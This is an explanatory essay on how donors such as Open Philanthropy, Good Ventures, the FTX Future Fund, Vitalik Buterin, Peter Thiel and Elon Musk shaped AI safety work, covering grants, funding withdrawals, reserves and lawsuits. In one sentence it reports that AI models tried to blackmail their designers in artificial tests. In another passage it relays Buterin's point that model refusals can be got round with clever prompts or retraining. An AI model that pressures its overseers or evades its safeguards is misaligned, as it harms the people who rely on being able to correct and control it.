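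The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers had given the subject little thought but seemed broadly to support what the foundation wanted to do. The sample was probably friendlier than the profession, because a few prominent researchers whom the staff suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, and those who agreed knew that the foundation was about to fund research. Even so, the result seems to count against the argument, because Musk and Hawking had been in the headlines for more than a year and these researchers had not turned against the subject. Karnofsky could reply that the hostility would come with regulation, which hadn't arrived.

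Karnofsky's main precaution was to let experts choose the grantees. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have joined the 2015 grant competition if its own nontechnical staff had been picking the winners, because AI researchers were the best judges of which problems were promising and which people were good. But someone still has to choose the experts, and Karnofsky admitted that he might be in an "echo chamber", where his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced his views. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, who compared effective altruists' work on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, argue that claims to technical expertise are central to how the movement justifies its giving. They also find that the movement has an ambition to change what counts as expertise, though its own members dispute this ambition.

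### Which steps held up

Publicity did produce crude coverage, though unevenly, as the reporting on the 2015 open letter had already shown. There is less evidence that it produced premature regulation. Musk's speech to the governors in 2017 brought no general restriction on AI research, and politicians became seriously interested only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, recalled a forum at which Senator Chuck Schumer went round the room asking everyone to estimate the chance of doom. In the same piece, Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community and is very critical of it, complained that "manufactured urgency" was leading policymakers towards measures that might change nothing. Her complaint differs from Karnofsky's earlier fear that alarm would bring harmful rules.

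Academic researchers looked down on AI safety for years. They were put off by odd claims on the community's web forums and by its indifference to ordinary scientific publishing, but apparently not by fear of regulation. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics considered work on alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to what people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

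Interest in safety research has also grown while the warnings have become louder. Applications to MATS, the mentoring programme, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. Chatbots probably explain most of this growth, so it doesn't prove that publicity attracts researchers. But under Karnofsky's argument, publicity should have driven them away.

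The foundation's position has changed a lot. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving listed research on securing advanced AI among its successes. The research, at two think tanks, the Center for New American Security and RAND, included ways to enforce rules through the chips that AI runs on. Coefficient Giving also welcomed a growing "political appetite for related advocacy and communications", which had led to promising new projects. It pays for some communication itself, as the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI. Karnofsky had already left by then, as Open Philanthropy (2024) had announced his departure for a visiting post at Carnegie California, a think tank.

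Much of this change is consistent with what he wrote in 2016, because he objected to regulating the AI of that time. His example of a capable system was a program that learned to play Atari games, which would have given a regulator little to do. By 2025 the foundation could point to GPT-5, which had reached OpenAI's own "High" risk threshold for biological and chemical misuse, and to models that had tried to blackmail their designers in artificial tests.

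### Half a million for MIRI, thirty million for OpenAI

Karnofsky respected experts but did not always follow their advice. In 2016 the foundation gave MIRI $500,000 for general support although its technical advisers thought poorly of MIRI's main research, "agent foundations", the theory of how an ideal reasoner should think and act. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2016)* explained that the advisers saw limited potential in this work and agreed that it was unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the approach that the leading laboratories then took.

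Open Philanthropy funded MIRI anyway, because MIRI had been early to describe the problem of giving machines the right values, its research might improve, and the field needed more research of more kinds. The foundation thought it would probably renew the grant, but it wanted a better case for the relevance of MIRI's work, or impressive results from a newer programme on machine learning. MIRI could easily see which kind of work would bring in more money, although the foundation did not tell it what to conclude.

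In March 2017 the foundation gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, sixty times as much. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and the foundation responded by proposing a larger grant of $10 million a year for three years. Under the terms in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member oversaw its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week. The foundation justified the grant mainly by this partnership, and much less by what the money would buy.

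The grant followed from the reasoning in the 2016 essay. Only a few organisations were trying to build transformative AI and also employed top researchers, and Open Philanthropy thought working closely with one of them would raise the "general profile and legitimacy" of work on AI risk. Karnofsky would try to persuade researchers in their own meetings rather than appeal to the public through the newspapers.

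Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important. It is much harder to establish whether the seat on the board changed how OpenAI behaved. Years after the grant ran out, a former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for talk about the downsides. That is one anonymous account, but it describes the sort of imbalance the partnership should have helped to prevent.

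Working from the inside also made it awkward to criticise OpenAI in public. OpenAI staff reviewed the foundation's explanation of the grant before publication. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advisers to the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. A scholarly chapter, *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, describes the tension in trying to make AI safer by helping leading laboratories advance it. It also finds the field's philanthropy "unusually focused on technical, rather than social issues", which is roughly what Karnofsky's plan would lead one to expect.

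### Choosing grantees

Donors can influence public debate by funding people who already share their views, without telling anyone what to say. This kind of influence is the best documented because donors describe it themselves. Coefficient Giving acknowledged in 2025 that some conservative groups capable of useful work on AI policy might not be "a good fit" for Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Coefficient Giving offers to help such groups find other backers, but until they do, fewer conservatives will be making the case for AI safety.

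There is less evidence that donors determine which research topics become popular. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model's network) "misguided", and attributes it to the leaders of Anthropic "and associated grantmakers". Saphra and a co-author, Sarah Wiegreffe, joked that students need advisers, funders need grant recipients, and there is free pizza. But Hendrycks has his own research priorities to defend, and students may have found the subject fascinating. To show that grants caused the surge, researchers would have to compare it with what unfunded researchers chose to study, and neither Hendrycks nor Saphra attempts that.

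### Good Ventures withdraws

In June 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work at once. In a mild official explanation, it said that its leaders had spread themselves too thin, that every new cause took their time and energy, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. These areas made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. Good Ventures made clear that it, not the staff of Open Philanthropy, had made the decision.

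Moskovitz was franker in the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*, Alexander Berger's post on a web forum for effective altruists. He thought "PR risk" was too narrow a description of his reasons. His energy, attention and political influence were more limited than his money, and he was anxious about retribution for his political work that year. He also felt responsible for grantees he could not possibly know, and outsiders held him responsible for even more. People in San Francisco blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney he hadn't voted for, because of a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later backed Boudin.

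Moskovitz had also lost patience with the rationalist community, a circle of writers and readers around the web forum LessWrong. Rationalists try to judge an argument separately from the speaker's other opinions, which they call decoupling. He thought this made room for people with fringe views. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," he wrote, even if supporting it seemed likely to do good on balance.

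Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs LessWrong, objected that Good Ventures was "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions". His organisation could no longer get a grant, although it worked on AI safety, a cause that Good Ventures still supported. Moskovitz did not really deny this. He replied that he had first tried to make finer distinctions between grants, but could not predict from a proposal which ones he would regret, so he had resorted to "broad strokes". Another commenter pointed out that most of the bad press about effective altruism concerned areas that Good Ventures would keep funding. Moskovitz agreed that the bad press would continue, and said he just wanted less of it.

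A donor's small cut can remove much of a grantee's funding. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a staff member at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, wrote that Good Ventures had stopped funding areas that had supported much of the organisation's work over the previous 18 months. Another fund agreed to support the insect research through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

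These withdrawals are direct evidence that a donor's discomfort can remove a subject from a field's agenda, but they don't give much reason to think Moskovitz wanted to muffle warnings about AI. The withdrawals that commenters could identify mostly concerned animals, and he said that AI safety deserved more of his attention. The closest case is research on "digital minds", the question of whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore it and Good Ventures declined. In October 2025 Good Ventures reversed that decision and said it would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy.

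### What grantees leave unsaid

The exits could also affect people who never lost a grant. Good Ventures published no list of the areas it was leaving, so forum users pieced one together. Applicants who don't know the limits have to guess, and cautious ones will stay well inside them. The foundation's own staff had a similar problem, since Berger said they would now set a higher bar for any grant that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention. Moskovitz explained so little because he had found that each further detail gave people in the community something else to argue with him about.

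When Habryka pressed him on how people were reacting, Moskovitz conceded that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He added that he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. The concession is weaker evidence than it looks, because Moskovitz did not work in the office and said he was relying on Habryka's reading of people's feelings. The evidence is therefore one aggrieved grantee's account, which Moskovitz found believable.

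Some people do speak up. Habryka told Moskovitz in the same public thread that the foundation's grants, taken together, were bad for the world, and in 2026 Moskovitz was among the first backers of a new grant programme that Habryka had started. Transformer criticised the community's closeness to its funders at length and told its readers that the largest of those funders also funded Transformer. But these examples can't show how common self-censorship is, because people who keep quiet don't leave a record. A confidential survey of grantees would be far more informative.

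Communities can also discourage criticism without a donor's involvement. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited a collection of papers critical of the AI industry, told Hendrix that reviewers at computer science venues had objected to earlier versions for being too negative about the field or for discussing who holds power in it.

### Careers and a shared culture

Donors strongly influence who enters the field. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds training and career support, reports that the team gave away over $150 million in 2025. The team's 11 staff make up a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers. According to Metcalf, who gave no source, nonprofits linked to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, which place people in the offices of US lawmakers.

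AI safety researchers encounter the same funders and organisations throughout their careers. According to Transformer, a circle of like-minded donors funds the main training programmes, and METR, which tests the most advanced AI models, has hired people from Coefficient Giving, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and the careers service 80,000 Hours. A young researcher may reasonably worry that offending one funder would reduce their chances of getting grants or jobs elsewhere. It is much less certain whether researchers actually change what they say for this reason. Many trainees go on to work at AI companies, where their employer has far more influence over them than a philanthropist does.

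The most detailed outside account of this world is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Ahmed and four colleagues. An epistemic culture is a group's way of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. The team began in 2022. Ahmed explained on the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that they first looked at who had received money from the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's grant programme. They then analysed four places where the community's ideas develop and spread: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where the team worked, lists a companion project on how alignment researchers work.

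Ahmed and colleagues concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety had merged into a single community, in which recruiting and research reinforce each other. Newcomers read the same few books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. They often publish on forums without peer review, and others quickly build on their posts. Wealthy donors and a lot of volunteer labour sustain the community, whose influence also reaches people outside it. Ahmed said some computer science professors used Future Fund money to free themselves from a semester's teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant, without looking into the ideas behind it.

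The method works well for tracing how ideas travel, but it cannot show that money changed anyone's mind. A study that starts with one donor's grantees is bound to find people connected by money. The researchers also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, such as the one working on AI ethics, so they cannot say whether AI safety is unusually inward-looking for a small field. They did not test whether the community's fears are correct. Ahmed considers those fears speculative and regards the release of ChatGPT as a marketing stunt.

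In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main result. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations seriously. The sample is tiny and was judged by one person, and Navaie thinks mainstream AI research is also short of independent checking. Still, the result suggests that the community's main weakness may be a lack of outsiders who test its work, since its researchers seem quite willing to admit doubt.

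### Many recommenders, one donor

Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund partly addresses the problem of one donor's taste. Its evaluators each value the applicants separately, so they don't have to agree. Suppose eleven of them think a project is worthless and one thinks it is the best on the list. A committee that voted would reject it. Tallinn's software sends some of the money wherever that one evaluator thinks it will do the most good, so the project can still win a grant if Tallinn gives the evaluator enough weight.

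Tallinn still makes the final decisions, and he publishes his priorities. They include restrictions on AI such as certificates for data centres, speed limits on development, liability laws, committees with a veto, and off-switches, as well as constructive projects such as medical AI. An applicant who wants to campaign for off-switches therefore knows where to apply, while one who thinks such restrictions are foolish may not bother. Tallinn may influence what people say as much as Moskovitz does, but outsiders can see his preferences and allow for them, whereas it is much harder to guess what Good Ventures will tolerate.

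Habryka, who had worked on the fund, said Open Philanthropy's staff repeatedly discouraged him from this work and refused to help pay to develop a related programme meant to attract other donors. Moskovitz said he regretted this if it had happened. Another participant saw nothing wrong with the refusal, because Tallinn was already paying and a fund that relied on Open Philanthropy's money would not have been independent of it.

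### Keeping a donor at arm's length

Open Philanthropy recognised early that its size could distort its grantees' work. In its 2017 account of the OpenAI grant, it explained that it hesitated to supply too much of any organisation's budget because the grantee would come to depend on it and answer mainly to it. The foundation would then have to either give advice that no other funder could balance or leave the grantee accountable to almost nobody. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding, but less so with its share at other groups working on AI risk.

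Many grantees now limit how much of their funding can come from any one donor. This protects their freedom to speak only if the other donors would stay when the largest one left. Donors who rely on the same advisers, or dislike the same controversies, may well leave together.

An endowment would give grantees stronger protection, because the donor gives a large sum once to a legally independent organisation and can't take it back. Moskovitz had proposed this himself, hoping it would make him less responsible for what the money paid for, but his team persuaded him that critics would blame him anyway. They were probably right about the critics. Still, a grantee with an endowment could say what it liked even if the donor's reputation suffered. Moskovitz said he might return to the idea if the field never found enough other funders.

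Disclosure is much easier. When Ahmed presented her study at Princeton, a philosopher asked whether the community had anything like the disclosures in research funded by tobacco companies. Ahmed answered that she had found the opposite, including forum posts suggesting that people omit or play down a project's ties to effective altruism. Practice varies a good deal, and Open Philanthropy went as far as disclosing Karnofsky's engagement. Disclosure helps readers judge what a grantee has written, but they still can't see what the grantee decided to leave out.

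### The cost of waiting

Karnofsky weighed publicity mainly by its effects on researchers and regulators, but the public also had an interest in being told about the risks. He thought there was at least a one in ten chance that a technology with "potentially globally catastrophic consequences" would arrive within 20 years, and people usually expect those who know of such a danger to tell them plainly. He hoped to interest people in reducing the risks without leading them to see AI as more threatening than positive.

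He was open about his views. His estimate was on the foundation's website, and he thought a catastrophic accident fairly unlikely, so a louder warning might have overstated what he believed. The public had also heard about the danger from Musk and Hawking. But until the panic of September 2026, most people did not know that many AI researchers took it seriously. No single donor is to blame for that, but few people other than donors could have afforded to tell the public sooner.

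Karnofsky's own case for early research makes the delay harder to defend. He argued that philanthropists should start long before the technology arrives, because fields and institutions take many years to grow. Public understanding and competent regulators also take years to develop. By 2025 Coefficient Giving wrote of a "narrow window of opportunity".

People inside the community have criticised both its silence and its public messaging. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports what AI safety experts said about the community's mistakes in interviews between March 2023 and February 2024. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the 17 experts' answers included neglect of policy, which fits the charge that the field stayed quiet for too long, and counterproductive messaging, which Karnofsky had been trying to avoid.

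## What happened when donors collapsed or broke with the field?

Good Ventures gave up only a small part of its grantmaking in 2024 and went on paying for AI safety. Four other rich backers parted more dramatically from the field, or from organisations they had helped to build. Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune turned out to depend on his customers' deposits, and its collapse left dozens of people without money they had been counting on. Vitalik Buterin publicly criticised the politics of an institute he had made rich, Peter Thiel came to see people he had funded as a threat to civilisation, and Elon Musk sued OpenAI. These three breaks caused a lot of embarrassment but surprisingly little financial damage.

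### The FTX Future Fund

Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and had promised to give away nearly everything he earned. He wanted the money to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In February 2022 his foundation opened the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly up to $1 billion. Its staff gave more than a hundred outsiders their own budgets for recommending grants, so many recipients had never dealt with Bankman-Fried or anyone at FTX.

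The fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, several times what FLI's 2015 competition had awarded. The company Ought received $5 million to build Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million for alignment theory. A training programme for students got $490,000, and AI Impacts got $250,000 for a survey on when researchers expect machines to outperform people. In September the fund also offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for essays that changed its staff's minds about AI. It closed before it could judge the entries, and Open Philanthropy later ran a much smaller contest in its place.

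In early November 2022 CoinDesk, a news site, reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held much of its wealth in a token that FTX itself had issued. Within days, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay, because Alameda had been using the money. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quotes the letter in which they regretted "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" and condemned any deception by FTX's leaders. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

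People who had been promised grants didn't get them. Those who had already been paid risked having to return the money, because US bankruptcy law allows an estate to recover gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it failed. A supplier who sold the company something at a fair price can usually keep the payment, but a charity gave nothing in return, so having accepted the money in good faith is a weak defence. A small organisation with a Future Fund grant in the bank therefore had to treat it as a possible debt of unknown size that might fall due years later.

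Some grantees returned FTX's money without waiting for a court. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems honest, gave up $1.25 million, saying it morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Effective Ventures, then the umbrella charity for the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The estate also went to court for records of $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety.

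The FTX estate made far more from an investment in Anthropic than from any charity. FTX had put $500 million into the company in 2022, and the estate sold the shares two years later for about $1.3 billion. Sales like this and a recovery in cryptocurrency prices allowed the estate to promise most customers more than the dollar value of their accounts on the day of the bankruptcy. This was a lucky outcome for customers, who had never agreed to finance alignment theory or anything else. In November 2022, many of them had reason to think their savings were gone.

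### The damage to reputations

There is no good measure of how much public trust the AI safety community lost because of the scandal, but it hurt effective altruism because the movement claimed to be unusually careful about evidence when it gave money away and had apparently been much less careful about where the money came from. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders, had encouraged Bankman-Fried as a student to earn money in order to give it away, and later advised the Future Fund. Former colleagues of Bankman-Fried told Time that they had warned leading effective altruists about his conduct years before the collapse.

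The association has also outlasted the fund, which existed for nine months. Nirit Weiss-Blatt still counted Bankman-Fried among the field's main donors in 2025, and Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues began their study of the community by looking at who had taken his money. Neither fact is a reason to doubt the research he paid for, and there is no sign that the AI grantees knew about the fraud. But a think tank that took his money and wants to advise a government has to care that its critics can easily and truthfully say so.

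The collapse also left the field more dependent on its largest funder, Open Philanthropy. The Future Fund had been on course to become a second major source of money, with its own staff and its own views on what to fund. Open Philanthropy invited the Future Fund's stranded grantees to apply to it instead, which kept some projects alive but left applicants with only one large funder again.

### A billion dollars in dog coins

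Vitalik Buterin's largest charitable fortune came from Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose creators sent him about half of all the coins without asking, so that they could use his name in advertising. According to Buterin's account in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (Malwa, 2026), the coins reached a book value of over $1 billion in 2021, and he wanted to get rid of them before the bubble burst. He sold what he could and gave $50 million to GiveWell. He gave half of the remaining coins to CryptoRelief, an Indian Covid fund, and the other half to FLI.

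Buterin expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for its share, but it got roughly $500 million. He could be so wrong because the paper value of a coin holding, which is the latest market price multiplied by the number of coins, can differ greatly from what the holding sells for. The latest price may come from someone buying a few hundred dollars' worth. Anyone selling trillions of coins soon runs out of buyers at that price and has to accept less and less, and other holders who see this may sell too.

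SHIB looked especially fragile. Its anonymous founder had written that the coin would survive as long as Buterin did not sell, according to Fortune (2021). After Buterin's donations, its price fell by 33%, cutting the total value of all SHIB by nearly $4 billion. But there were far more buyers than Buterin had assumed, and the price did not go to zero.

ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a database page that reproduces FLI's tax filings, lists $670.5 million in contributions for 2021, up from less than half a million the year before. Nearly all of it was Buterin's gift, valued when it arrived. FLI also reported losing $123.6 million on asset sales that year. Subtracting that loss leaves about $547 million, a little above the round number Buterin gives. FLI therefore kept roughly 82 cents of each dollar of paper value, while Buterin had expected it to keep between one and a half and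 four cents.

After selling the coins, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lost a further $150.8 million on investments in 2022, according to its accounts. Shares and cryptocurrencies both fell that year. Over the two years, FLI lost about $274 million of a gift that had been worth about $670 million on paper, but it still had more money than almost any other organisation in the field.

### Buterin's complaint

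*The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024), published in Politico when FLI had about two dozen employees, described Buterin's gift and the network FLI was building to influence governments. Critics of FLI's policies began to mention Buterin too. He answered on 13 March 2026 in a long post on X. The passage reproduced in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* opens with a complaint about posts "connecting me to various policy actions that they take". Dustin Moskovitz had made much the same complaint about his own grantees two years earlier.

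Buterin wrote that in 2021 FLI showed him a plan covering biological, nuclear and AI risks, and work on peace and on helping people find out what is true. He said FLI had since made "cultural and political action" its primary method. He had raised his concerns with FLI several times before going public.

Buterin worries that large, coordinated political spending can have unintended results, including solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile". His main example comes from biosafety. FLI wants AI models, and the machines that manufacture DNA, to refuse dangerous requests. Buterin thinks people can easily get around such refusals by tricking a model with clever prompts or retraining it to drop its restrictions. In the post, which Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes at length, he says that relying on refusals might lead to a ban on models that anyone can download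 and alter, because the safeguards fail on them. Someone might then propose helping one well-meaning AI company dominate the world so that no one else can catch up, which he thinks would turn everyone else into an enemy.

The start of this argument is stronger than the end. Safeguards on AI models fail under determined attack, and nobody can reliably keep them on a model whose files are public. But of Buterin's two examples, the check inside a DNA synthesiser is less fragile, because retraining a chatbot doesn't remove it. Even an imperfect safeguard may stop careless or unskilled people. And FLI does nothing close to supporting a single dominant company. It takes no money from AI companies, and Buterin himself praised it for studying how to avoid concentrations of power.

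Another of his objections applies to any strategy that relies on regulation. Governments that restrict a dangerous technology usually exempt their own security agencies, which may be among the most dangerous users. He cited leaks from government laboratories as an example. This is a good reason to write laws without such exemptions, or to distrust laws that contain them, but a weaker reason to leave companies unregulated, since that would not make the agencies any safer.

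FLI did not immediately answer CoinDesk's questions about the post, but Buterin had reported its reasoning fairly generously. FLI believes that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is approaching fast, and that it must act aggressively to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies. If FLI is right about the speed, a careful research programme of the kind Buterin thought he was funding might finish too late to matter. Buterin and FLI still agree about a lot. He welcomed the declaration of AI policy priorities that had drawn support from Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, and called it a "very good philosophical path forward".

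FLI's accounts support part of his description. Its *Finances* page lists $5.8 million for media and outreach in 2025. In the version from a year earlier, that category made up 11% of about $17 million, or a little under $2 million, so outreach spending had roughly tripled. But it was still only an eighth of FLI's 2025 spending. Grants to other charities were by far the largest item, at $26.7 million, and the totals don't show how much of that went to research and how much to campaigning.

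### An endowment with no donor

FLI lost no money in its break with Buterin because he had already handed over the whole gift. FLI calls the gift "unconditional" and writes that he has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions. It adds that part of the gift serves as an endowment, which helps guarantee FLI's independence.

Strictly speaking, an endowment is money a donor gives on the condition that the recipient preserves it and spends only the income. The Future of Life Institute's audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 show no donor restrictions on any of its assets. FLI more precisely describes its reserves as funds "functioning as an endowment", an accounting term for money that a board has chosen to save and may later choose to spend.

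FLI no longer holds most of these reserves itself. In 2022 it gave $372.7 million to other charities and ended the year with $11.6 million. Some of the money went to organisations it had set up. The *Future of Life Institute* page in Kindora's grants database lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25 million for the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora dates both grants to 2025, which can't be right, since FLI's audited grants for that year total $26.7 million. Lightcone had already reported revenue of $163.3 million for 2022 and assets of $147.7 million, according to Siviq, another database of charity filings.

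FLI now depends on money that comes back to it from Lightcone. In 2025 Lightcone supplied $45.2 million of FLI's $45.4 million in revenue, and all other donors together gave less than $37,000. The picture was similar in 2024. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists a $21.05 million grant to FLI, which almost exactly matches FLI's 2024 income minus the $85,000 from individual and new donors. Kindora names FLI's president, Max Tegmark, as Lightcone's leader, and FLI's executive director sits on Lightcone's board. Lightcone disclosed in its 2022 filing that its president and treasurer were relatives.

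The arrangement is legal, and FLI discloses it in its audited accounts. It also gives FLI the independence that supporters of endowments hope for. Buterin could publicly attack FLI's strategy, and FLI could ignore him without laying anyone off. A grantee of Good Ventures would have taken a much bigger risk by ignoring its funder.

But FLI is also protected from everyone else. A charity that has to raise its budget every year must keep persuading donors that its work is worth funding, and those it fails to persuade can leave. FLI's five directors mainly have to persuade each other, and two of the people who run FLI also help run the foundation that funds it. If Buterin is right that FLI has chosen a bad strategy, nobody outside can make it reconsider by withholding money. Judging by its accounts, FLI seems to be a very rich organisation that answers to hardly anyone, which is nearly the opposite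 of the crypto billionaire's mouthpiece that its critics often describe.

This independence may not last, because FLI will eventually need donors again if it spends down its reserves. It spent $17.4 million in 2024 and $46.2 million in 2025. At the 2025 rate, the sum Lightcone held at the end of 2022 would pay for little more than three years, although investment gains and other reserves may extend that.

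Buterin gave the other half of the coins to CryptoRelief, which sold them about as successfully as FLI did. It used part of the proceeds to fund medical infrastructure in India and another part to support Balvi, Buterin's own research initiative. Buterin kept some influence over how that money was used, and he has had no comparable public quarrel about it.

### Peter Thiel changes sides

Thiel's gifts to the institute now called MIRI were small compared with Buterin's, but they came when it had few other supporters. He also spoke at its conferences and invested early in DeepMind, whose founders he met through the same circle. OpenAI named him as one of its backers when it launched in December 2015.

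Thiel had his own reasons for being interested in MIRI. He has argued for years that technological progress outside computing has been disappointing since about 1970, and a group that expected machines to transform the world stood out from the general lack of ambition. In the 2000s, MIRI hoped to build a superintelligence safely and before anyone else, a goal that both donors who wanted faster progress and donors who feared disaster could support.

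MIRI's plans changed more than Thiel's did. As AI improved and the institute's own research stalled, Eliezer Yudkowsky became convinced that the technology would probably kill everyone, and MIRI began to campaign for a halt. In a speech at the Oxford Union in January 2023, Thiel mocked the pessimism of the people he had once supported. Later that year, according to Keach Hagey, a biographer of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Thiel warned Altman that Yudkowsky had convinced half of OpenAI's staff. In private lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, Thiel argued that a modern Antichrist would win power by promising to save people from technology. He gave Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the type.

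Theology aside, Thiel objects to the remedy and does not deny that AI could be dangerous. He thinks people who are frightened enough of extinction will accept a world government with the power to stop research anywhere, and that such a government would be at least as bad as the dangers it was supposed to prevent. He likes to cite an essay by Nick Bostrom that considers worldwide surveillance as a possible defence against very destructive inventions. Buterin has a similar fear of "authoritarian" solutions, but he still wants to reduce the risk from AI.

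Anyone who wants a global halt faces a real difficulty, because a halt that no one can enforce will not work. But enforcement comes in degrees, and governments already restrict nuclear material across borders without a world state. Thiel moves very quickly from the need for inspectors to the threat of tyranny. He also has large investments in AI and in Palantir, a data company that sells to armies and intelligence agencies.

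MIRI lost very little money when Thiel, a famous supporter, turned against it. In 2021 it had received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and about $4 million from Buterin, many times what Thiel had ever given it in a year. By the time he was comparing its co-founder to the Antichrist, MIRI had no funding from him left to lose.

### Elon Musk goes to court

Musk is the only one of the four who took an organisation he had funded to court. He founded OpenAI in December 2015 with Altman and a group of researchers, five months after FLI announced the grants that his $10 million had made possible. Google already owned DeepMind, and Musk did not trust Google to control a technology as powerful as AI alone. OpenAI would be a nonprofit that shared its work for everyone's benefit. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his contributions at $38 million,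 while The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts them at about $44 million. Both figures are more than the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI.

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computers they needed. According to emails that OpenAI later published, Musk was willing to create a company but wanted majority ownership and control, and at another point he suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla. The others refused. Musk left the board in February 2018 and his support ended. The next year OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

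After Musk left, OpenAI could not easily replace him with another donor, so it turned to investors. His departure may have hastened this change, although OpenAI's costs grew so quickly that no philanthropist was likely to cover them for long. When he left, he also gave up what influence he had over how OpenAI made the change.

Musk kept warning about AI while starting companies to build it. In March 2023 he signed FLI's call for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and in the same month he registered a new AI company, xAI. His reasoning seems to have been consistent. He helped start OpenAI because he did not trust Google, and he started xAI because he did not trust OpenAI. Each time, he added another laboratory to the race he was warning about. His AI business is now called SpaceXAI. FLI thanks Musk on its website for paying for its first grants, but lists SpaceXAI among the companies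 whose money it will not accept.

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A charitable trust exists when someone gives property for a particular public purpose and the recipient is bound to use it that way. Musk argued that his donations had created one and that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had broken it for their own profit. His lawyer told jurors that the two men "stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyer answered that Musk had failed to get his way and had gone to court only after founding a competitor. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued he had given the money without conditions. Besides damages, Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and undo OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to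 appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

The jury in Oakland heard three weeks of testimony and rejected Musk's case on 18 May 2026 after two hours of deliberation. It found only that Musk had sued too late, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains, and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. The cut-off dates differed by claim and ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, according to The American Bazaar. Musk wanted the time limit to run from when he discovered the alleged wrongdoing, but no juror agreed. Their view is easy to understand, since OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm in 2019. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims.

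Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult. She had said substantial evidence supported the verdict, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. A successful appeal would only reopen the question of whether OpenAI had broken a trust, which the jury never reached.

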